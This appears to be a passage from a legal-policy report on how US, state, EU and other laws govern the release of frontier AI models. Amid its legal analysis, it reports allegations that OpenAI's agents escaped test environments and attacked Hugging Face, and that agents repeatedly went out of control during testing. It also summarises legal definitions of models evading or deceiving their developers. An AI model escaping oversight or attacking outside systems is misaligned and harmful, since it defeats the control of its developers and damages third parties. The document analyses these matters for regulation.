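*Junger v. Daley* (2000) has more legal force. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. The federal appeals court for the region ruled that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said courts must also consider what the code does when deciding whether the government may restrict it.

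Mark and Scher apply this reasoning separately to an AI model's algorithms and its weights. The algorithms for training and running a model are probably protected, because engineers write, read and discuss them. The weights are probably not protected, because, like object code, they instruct a machine and express no ideas to a reader. One objection is that a language model's function is to produce language, so it may be impossible to separate its function from its expression.

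They think the First Amendment probably protects what people write with a model, just as it protects writing done with other tools. The model itself would have no rights. Readers have rights too, since the Supreme Court has protected Americans' right to receive even foreign propaganda. A customer might therefore be able to challenge a ban that the developer had accepted.

Others doubt that the outputs are speech at all. The law professor Peter Salib, in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, and Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison, in *Intentionally Unintentional*, make related arguments that speech requires someone who means to say something. A developer does not know what its model will tell a particular user, and the user may get an answer quite unlike what they wanted. Mark and Scher reply that a person who uses an unpredictable tool still has an intention.

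If a model is a product, the government can regulate its safety much as it regulates cars. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. The judge was not prepared to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

A court might be able to uphold a rule about hacking without settling this question. Courts have accepted that code can be expressive but still upheld restrictions on software for copying protected DVDs, because the restrictions concerned what the software did. Mark and Scher cite similar decisions on computer files for making guns. A researcher who publishes a small model's weights to explain a new training method would have a better First Amendment claim than a company selling access to a model that can hack into banks.

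### When a licence is a prior restraint

If releasing a model is speech, stopping the release is a prior restraint, a restriction imposed before the speech occurs. Courts are even more wary of prior restraints than of punishment after the speech. When the government tried to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, the Supreme Court refused to block publication. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that to justify blocking it, publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

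The government met a similar test in a trial court in 1979, when a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published much of the same information. A court order against publishing model weights could fail in the same way if someone leaked them.

Mark and Scher think a licensing law could avoid the Pentagon Papers test, because it would set conditions for release instead of banning particular ideas. The Supreme Court allows some licensing of expression if the system has safeguards against censorship. The Court developed these safeguards in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) and later cases. *Freedman* concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. The June letter to Anthropic would compare poorly with a law that had these safeguards.

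| Safeguard | What a release law could provide | The June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | A published test for refusing a release | Named two models; set out no general test |
| A prompt decision | A short deadline, after which the developer may release | Took effect immediately and lasted 18 days |
| Review by a court | A quick hearing before a judge | No review under the Administrative Procedure Act |
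| Burden of proof on the government | Officials must show that the model is dangerous | The company had to apply for a licence |

The full set of safeguards may be unnecessary if the law is content-neutral, meaning it applies regardless of what anyone says. Officials would still need clear standards, and courts would still need the power to review their decisions. A test of whether a model can break into a network on its own has a good chance of counting as content-neutral, because it measures what the model does. If it does count, the law would have to serve an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

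A test of whether a model will explain how to make a dangerous virus looks more like a rule about content. The government would then have to show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, which is difficult but possible. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful methods of resolving conflict, and did not require proof that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think the same reasoning could support limits on models that help people make biological weapons. They expect limits based on speculative claims about losing control of AI to be harder to defend.

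Targeted measures would be easier to defend under the tailoring requirement. For example, the government could more easily justify a temporary delay while a developer fixed its virus filter than an indefinite ban on the whole model, which would also stop people using it to write essays.

### Secret orders and secret thresholds

The Fifth Amendment prevents the federal government from taking a person's or company's property without due process of law. A company usually has a right to notice, a chance to respond and an impartial decision-maker. Courts decide how much process is due by weighing the private interest, the risk of a mistake and the burden on the government of adding safeguards.

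A developer first has to show a protected interest. Mark and Scher think courts are unlikely to find one in a model that does not exist yet, although money already spent on development could strengthen the claim. The claim is stronger after launch. Anthropic, for example, had customers and contracts for Fable 5 to lose when the Commerce Department's letter arrived.

A company keeps its right to respond when the government acts against it on national security grounds. In 2012 President Barack Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farm projects near a US Navy site. The Defense Production Act barred courts from reviewing his decision. But the federal appeals court in Washington ruled in 2014 that Ralls could challenge the procedure, and that the government should have given it the unclassified evidence and a chance to respond. By the same reasoning, the rule against ordinary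 lawsuits over export letters would probably not stop a developer from bringing a due process claim.

The government can sometimes act first and hold a hearing later, for example when it seizes contaminated food. It could make the same argument for suspending a model that people were already using to write attack code. The argument would justify a short suspension more easily than one that lasted months without a hearing. Judge Lin's ruling against the Pentagon in the supply-chain dispute rested partly on the lack of a hearing.

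A company singled out by the government could also claim unequal treatment, which the Supreme Court allows if the government had no rational reason to treat it differently from others in the same position. Rozenshtein reported that officials had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Still, Mark and Scher consider such claims very unlikely to succeed against a licensing agency, and advise regulators to document their reasons. Almost any real difference between two companies' safeguards would probably be enough to justify treating them differently.

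The June order's secret threshold causes no due process problem while the review remains voluntary, because a developer loses nothing by misjudging whether its model is covered. If Congress made the threshold binding, developers could face penalties for breaking a rule they were not allowed to read. The *Ralls* decision suggests a compromise in which the government could keep its test questions classified but tell a developer which dangerous tasks its model had completed, and let the developer dispute the result. The government would also need to tell developers whether a model was covered before it could fairly punish them for releasing it.

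## State laws and the federal attempt to displace them

Congress has not passed a law on releasing frontier models, so state legislatures have written their own. California's law took effect in January 2026, New York's will follow in January 2027, and Illinois and Connecticut passed laws in 2026. The Trump administration wants a single national policy to replace state AI laws, but the President cannot override them by executive order.

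### What SB 53 requires

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was more ambitious. The bill passed the legislature in 2024 and dealt with models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would also have created a state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee their development, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that the state needed safety rules but wanted them based on evidence about how AI systems were developing.

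The law he signed a year later, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), relies mainly on disclosure. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

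- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user

A large frontier developer (one that also passes the revenue test) must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, what it does about the danger, how it uses outside evaluators and how it protects unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

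The act sets no minimum level of safety. Each company chooses its own thresholds and can relax them later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days of the change. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires companies to "adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice and communicate honestly about it".

A developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model before deploying it or at the same time. The report must describe the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators were involved.

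Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the California Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Loss of control of a model or theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. Actual harm from a catastrophic risk also counts. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

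The act bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. A company has a defence if its statement was reasonable at the time and made in good faith.

The act bars retaliation against employees who assess or manage these risks and who report a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. An employee who sues under these provisions can win only an injunction and attorneys' fees, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025).

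Only the attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which apply just to large developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. One maximum penalty would equal 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue and 0.005% for one with $20 billion.

Under SB 53, developers do not need a permit to release a model, and officials cannot use the act to block or delay a release. If a company releases a model whose risk exceeds the limit for release in its own framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty afterwards.

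### What the state can learn and what it cannot check

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. This gives California regular information about models that nobody outside the company can use. The June order does not require developers to give federal officials this information.

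However, the company runs the tests and writes the summary itself. The act gives officials no right to examine the model, repeat the tests or interview the staff who ran them. A company can therefore comply even if its tests miss a dangerous ability, and the state would have no independent way to notice. Companies can also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

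Whistleblowers can fill some of these gaps because they know what a summary leaves out. The attorney general can also issue subpoenas during an investigation, but the investigation of OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack shows how little they may produce. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. The company allegedly sent mainly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI calls its efforts "extensive and transparent", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

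California also needs people who can understand what developers send. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

Before SB 53 passed, OpenAI (2025) asked California to treat a developer as compliant if it signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The legislature accepted a much narrower version. The Office of Emergency Services can designate federal incident-reporting rules that developers may follow instead of the state's, but a developer that chooses the federal rules and then breaks them also violates SB 53.

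### New York's RAISE Act

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The developer would have judged the risk itself, but deploying a model that posed such a risk would have been unlawful even if the developer had disclosed everything.

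Amendments later removed that ban. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, she wrote that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" and announced that the legislature had agreed to change it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amendments replaced much of the text with language from California's law. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow safety frameworks, and report on new models when they deploy them.

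New York's RAISE Act kept some provisions of its own. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers, will supervise the act. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that this office can make rules, so it could add detail to developers' duties without another vote of the legislature. The law firm Davis Polk points out that developers must also file disclosures with the state. These filings inform the state, but the office has no power to reject a model because it is dangerous.

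Under Hochul's agreement with the legislature, if an unrelated company changes a frontier model and an incident follows, the original developer can also explain in its report the limits of what it knows, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). This matters most for open-weight models, whose developers often can't tell who has changed them or how.

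The legislature's original bill allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In December 2025, Hochul's office announced a maximum of $3 million for repeat violations, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* puts the final maximum at $1 million per violation.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
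| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster |
| Can officials block a release? | No | No |

### Illinois and Connecticut

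Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It requires large AI companies to write frameworks for reducing risk and undergo independent annual audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). The audits go further than the disclosure rules in California and New York because someone outside the company must examine its work. The largest developers promised such audits in the Joint Commitment less than three months later, but the Illinois act makes them a legal duty.

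Pritzker presented the law as part of a state-driven alternative to federal regulation. He said that "Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

Connecticut's law is narrower on frontier models. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions From the Trump Administration* describes an act of 27 May 2026 that protects frontier-model whistleblowers. Most of its other provisions concern particular uses of AI, such as hiring tools and companion chatbots.

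### The first alleged breach of SB 53

The first public allegation came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The company replied that the framework required the safeguards for such models only if they could also work independently for long periods, and admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

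The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the launch. But under SB 53 the company writes its own framework, and a vague framework is harder to break than a precise one. An attorney general bringing this case would first have to show that OpenAI's reading was wrong. Bonta's office told Fortune only that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state". As of early December 2026, no public report of a penalty under SB 53 had appeared.

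### State action over the Hugging Face hack

The July hack prompted fifteen Republican attorneys general to open an inquiry by 4 August, Whitford (2026) reported in *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack*. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes their demand that OpenAI explain what happened.

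California already had some influence over OpenAI. When Attorney General Rob Bonta cleared its corporate restructuring in 2025, OpenAI signed a binding agreement that included security commitments, such as having an internal committee review the safety of each model. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) gives these details in a summary of a Politico report.

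Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days, and that the company missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by describing its test environments as secure and closely watched. OpenAI told reporters that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found.

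The first page of the complaint lists two legal grounds, unfair competition and public nuisance. SB 53 is not among them, although the law had been in force for more than six months when the hack occurred. This may be partly because the hack, the best-known loss of control so far, fell outside the law's definition of a critical safety incident and so outside the state's reporting rule. Nobody is known to have died or been physically injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. OpenAI might have had to report the hack if its agents had deceived the company in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, but both parts of that test are open to dispute.

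Other parts of SB 53 fit the allegations better. The state says OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, which resembles a breach of the act's duties to follow a framework and avoid false statements. But Bonta would have to show that the broken policies were part of the published framework, and that the statements concerned catastrophic risk or compliance with that framework. Unfair competition law covers misleading statements on any subject. Its civil penalties are at most $2,500 per violation, but a court can count many violations and order a company to change its conduct.

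### Private suits

Only the attorney general can collect penalties under SB 53, so people harmed by a model have turned to other laws. In September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's unfair competition and computer-access laws, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). The group wants an injunction to stop OpenAI from knowingly causing unauthorised access to computers.

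The suit also relies on a California law, in force since January, that bars a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes this provision and reports that OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. The nonprofit must still prove its case. The computer-access law punishes knowing access without permission, so the outcome may depend largely on what OpenAI's staff knew about the agents. The nonprofit alleges actual knowledge or wilful blindness.

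California courts sometimes let private plaintiffs use the unfair competition law to sue over a breach of another statute, even if that statute gives them no right to sue. A plaintiff could try this with SB 53. The developer would reply that the legislature reserved enforcement for the attorney general. The plaintiff would also have to show that it had lost money or property.

Some plaintiffs are asking for far more than SB 53 provides. On 12 November, four advocacy groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their case, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), argues that the companies have no reliable way to control their systems and "must be stopped". The groups want a court to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new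 models* (2026). Florida's attorney general made a similar request against OpenAI in September, Lotz reported.

An order of that kind would restrict releases more than any state AI law does, and a judge would impose it under a general statute that does not mention frontier models. Courts usually shape an injunction to fit a proven violation, so better isolation of test environments would be a more natural remedy for an escaped agent than a halt to the whole industry, particularly since the California legislature considered these risks and chose to require disclosure.

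### The December 2025 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, a few days before Hochul signed the original RAISE Act. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI and directs federal agencies to act against state laws that conflict with that policy.

The order required the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states. It suggested arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal rules or is otherwise unlawful. It also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a review identifying "onerous" state laws, including any that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

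The order also tells Commerce to withhold some federal broadband funds from states with onerous laws. These are the funds left from a state's share of the $42 billion programme after it has paid for building networks. Other agencies must consider whether they can make grants conditional on a state not enacting such laws, or on its agreeing not to enforce them while it receives the money.

This threat has legal limits. Under the Constitution, Congress controls federal spending, and the Supreme Court requires it to state the conditions on grants clearly. A federal appeals court in California ruled in 2018 that Trump needed authority from Congress to withhold grants from cities that refused to help with immigration enforcement. Congress funded the broadband programme in 2021 to extend internet access and set no condition about AI laws. But Commerce has some discretion over how states use the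 money, which strengthens its position. A state that depends on the funds may also choose to weaken its law rather than spend years in court.

### Federal involvement in court

The Justice Department does not appear to have sued over SB 53 or the RAISE Act. In August 2026, it supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). That law bans technology for making realistic nude images of people from ordinary photographs and carries penalties of $500,000 per violation.

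Despite the department's support for xAI, the judge refused on 4 September to grant an injunction blocking the law, mainly because the company had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The judge found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*. xAI has appealed, but its claim rests on the First Amendment, so the case will probably not test the argument about interstate commerce.

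xAI has also challenged Colorado's AI law, which mainly concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring. Faegre Drinker report that enforcement is on hold while the court considers xAI's request for an injunction, and that the state has replaced the original law with a much lighter one. Neither case shows how a court would treat a law that requires frontier developers to publish safety plans.

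### Why an executive order cannot displace state law

Preemption comes from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which gives the Constitution, federal statutes and treaties priority over state law. An agency's regulation can also displace state law if Congress gave the agency power to make it. The December order isn't based on any such power, so California can keep enforcing SB 53.

The closest precedent is *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). President George W. Bush had told state courts to follow an international court's ruling that the United States had violated the rights of Mexican prisoners. Texas refused, and the Supreme Court sided with the state because neither Congress nor a treaty had given the President power to override its rules of criminal procedure.

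The President has more power to displace state law in foreign affairs. In *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose Holocaust-era policies, because it interfered with agreements the President had made with European governments. The administration could argue that SB 53 similarly interferes with its policy on competition with China. But that case involved formal agreements with other countries, and a general wish for American companies to win a technological race is a much weaker basis for displacing a safety law.

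The December order seems written with this problem in mind, since it calls for legislation and for action by agencies that do have statutory powers. It directs the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a federal disclosure standard that would displace state ones. But Congress gave the FCC power over communications by wire and radio, and an AI model is not obviously either. In *Mozilla v. FCC* (2019), the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the FCC could not impose a blanket ban on state net-neutrality laws in an area where it lacked the power to regulate.

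The order also asks the FTC for a policy statement on when its ban on deception displaces state laws that require an AI model to alter truthful outputs. The statement would be guidance that courts need not follow. SB 53 has no rules on what models should say, so this argument for displacing state laws would hardly affect it.

### Do state rules burden interstate commerce?

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts have long inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce even where Congress has not legislated. The administration's practical complaint has some merit, because a developer trains one model for the whole country and could eventually face fifty sets of rules. California and New York already set different deadlines for reporting the same incident, and Illinois also requires audits.

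The Supreme Court made this kind of claim harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all of the pork sold there came from other states. The industry argued that the law in effect regulated farms across the country. The Court upheld the law, explaining that the main concern is discrimination against out-of-state businesses and that effects in other states are not enough to make a law invalid.

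SB 53 treats companies in every state alike, and several of the largest developers have their headquarters in California, so the law is hard to portray as protecting local firms. A challenger could still argue that the burden on commerce clearly exceeds the local benefits, a test that most of the justices in *Ross* were willing to keep. That burden is modest for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. Many large developers had already promised to publish safety frameworks, and a company can meet both states' deadlines by reporting within 72 hours.

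The claim would be stronger against a state that blocked releases. A developer could cut off one state's users more easily than it could check everyone's nationality, but it might delay a national launch rather than lose a market as large as California. Even then, a court would have to weigh the burden of the delay against the harm the state was trying to prevent. New York's original ban would have raised this problem.

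A First Amendment challenge to SB 53 may be more promising. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court thought the reports probably forced the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. A developer could argue that SB 53 does the same by making it publish its views on catastrophic risk. California would answer that a report on product tests is closer to a safety label, and courts give states more freedom to require factual statements about products.

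## Binding release rules outside the United States

The European Union and China both have binding rules for companies that offer advanced AI models to the public. The EU lets developers launch without permission, but they must then meet continuing duties or face large fines. China requires companies to clear a chatbot with the authorities before releasing it to the public. South Korea has a lighter law similar to the EU's, and the United Kingdom relies on developers agreeing to have their models tested.

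### How the AI Act reaches American developers

The AI Act's duties apply when a developer places a general-purpose model on the EU market, which means making it available there for the first time. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists programming interfaces, downloads, cloud services and integration into applications as ways to do this. The developer's nationality and the location of its servers make no difference. If a customer in Paris can buy access to a model running in California, the developer has placed that model on the EU market.

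A developer based outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative in the EU before launching a model there. It can avoid the Act by not releasing the model in the EU, but would then lose a very large market.

The Commission has also decided that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the duties of a developer only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 1.2 × 10^25, far more than most fine-tuning takes. Most companies that adapt an open-weight model therefore don't take on these duties, even if they remove its safeguards.

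Developers of open-weight models can skip some of the Act's paperwork unless the model poses systemic risk, in which case they have the same duties as other developers.

The FAQ summarises the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that departs from them risks a dispute.

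### From the compute threshold to release

The developer first has two weeks to tell the Commission that a model has reached or will reach the Act's compute threshold. If the developer argues that the model poses no systemic risk and the Commission disagrees, the duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold, so arguing does not delay them.

Suppose a company decides in March to train a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and plans to launch it in September. The Commission would learn of the model roughly six months before the launch, but the notice would not give it the model to test. Under the June order, US officials get access to the model for at most 30 days before the first trusted partners do.

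Article 55 of the Act gives developers four continuing duties. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including red-team tests. They must assess and reduce systemic risks that could arise from developing the model, placing it on the market or using it. They must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

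The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists hacking among the risks, along with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

These duties begin before launch, because the Commission's guidelines treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pre-training run, according to PPC Land. A developer that first tested a model on launch day would therefore already have broken the Act.

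The developer judges whether it has reduced the risks enough and launches when it chooses, without needing an official to approve the result. If the Commission disagrees, it has to start its own procedure to act.

### The code of practice

Article 55 leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral signed it that summer. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. By August 2026 most developers of the most advanced models had signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

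The code makes the Act's general duties much more specific. A signatory writes a safety framework, and then a report on each model that explains why its risks are acceptable. It gives the report to the AI Office by the time it places the model on the market, although the office can allow up to 15 more working days if the company supplies an interim version. The code also sets deadlines for a first report on a serious incident, counted from when the company becomes aware of it:

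| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

Signatories promise to proceed with developing, offering or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable, which comes close to a condition on release. This commitment resembles the ban that New York's legislature passed and then removed, and in both cases the company itself makes the judgement.

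The code also covers how companies organise themselves. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a signatory must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. The Joint Commitment calls for a similar structure, but in Europe a regulator can ask to see the documents.

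Signing is voluntary, and the code is not a law. Companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with Article 55, while those that don't have the same duties but must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate. Signing doesn't guarantee that the Commission will find a company compliant. The Act reserves a formal presumption of compliance for companies that follow a harmonised European standard, and the code is meant for use until one exists.

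For the first year, the AI Office also promised to treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That treatment ended on 2 August 2026, but the Act still requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

### Models that never leave the company

Lawyers and researchers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that its developer uses only internally.

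The best argument for coverage comes from recital 97 in the Act's preamble. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding on their own. Under recital 97, a model counts as placed on the market if the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The exception does not apply to models with systemic risk, so a frontier model could be covered even if no customer ever used it.

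Other provisions favour the developer. The Act does not apply to models made and used solely for scientific research and development, or to research and testing before a model reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo (2025) tries to reconcile the provisions in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, a memorandum from the safety organisation Apollo Research. Pistillo argues that the Act covers internal use unless its only purpose is scientific research, but does not cover testing before internal use begins.

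On this reading, a model that writes code for a company's products is covered, and one still being tested in the laboratory is not. A model that helps design its own successor is harder to classify, because the developer would call the work research, but it is also how the company makes its next product.

The Act applies to anyone who places an AI system on the market or puts it into service, but for general-purpose models it mentions only placing on the market. Apollo Research argues that frontier developers do not use bare models internally, because they build them into systems with tools and permissions. That is a fair description of how these companies work, but a court might still give weight to the Act's failure to mention putting general-purpose models into service.

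The second difficulty is that putting a system into service for one's own use means use "in the Union". If only engineers in San Francisco use the model, the Act may not cover it on this basis. It would be easier to argue that the Act applies if staff in a Dublin office used the model too.

### The Commission's powers and fines

The Commission alone enforces these rules, under *Article 88* of the Act. National authorities can ask it to act but cannot fine a developer of a general-purpose model for breaking them.

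The Commission can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a developer complies, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the developer's model. It can require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission may ask a developer to take steps to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". It may request risk-reduction measures only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk. The clause on restriction and recall does not repeat this condition and requires only that the request be "necessary and appropriate".

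The Commission can fine a developer that does not comply with a request, so this power is stronger than the word "request" suggests. It can also fine a developer that refuses access to a model or gives misleading answers. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce a risk, the Commission can make that offer binding. The Federal Trade Commission's settlements similarly make promises enforceable.

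The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. The percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, while the maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million.

Developers normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, but the Commission can act sooner in an emergency. They can then challenge a decision in the EU's courts, which can cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A company that received an export letter from the US Commerce Department would have far fewer ways to contest it.

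The powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. The EU amended the Act that summer through a law known as the AI Omnibus. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council decided on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The amendments postponed the rules on high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. They did not change the start date for the powers over general-purpose models. Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

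The Commission may lack the staff to use all these powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the AI Office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Before August, European officials relied on developers to give them access to models voluntarily. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new model. Landauro (2026), in *EU Commission in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over AI models*, reported that Anthropic had held four or five meetings with officials without discussing access to its models. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance specialists, a Commission spokesperson said that once the new powers began, officials would make sure they got access to Mythos if they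 needed it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. Companies whose models have systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Mätzler, who represents AI developers, had found the office very cooperative until then.

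The main test concerns the summer's hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies told the Commission about them before making them public, officials said in a report carried by Euronext. They also handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

On 11 September, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall publicly in connection with particular incidents.

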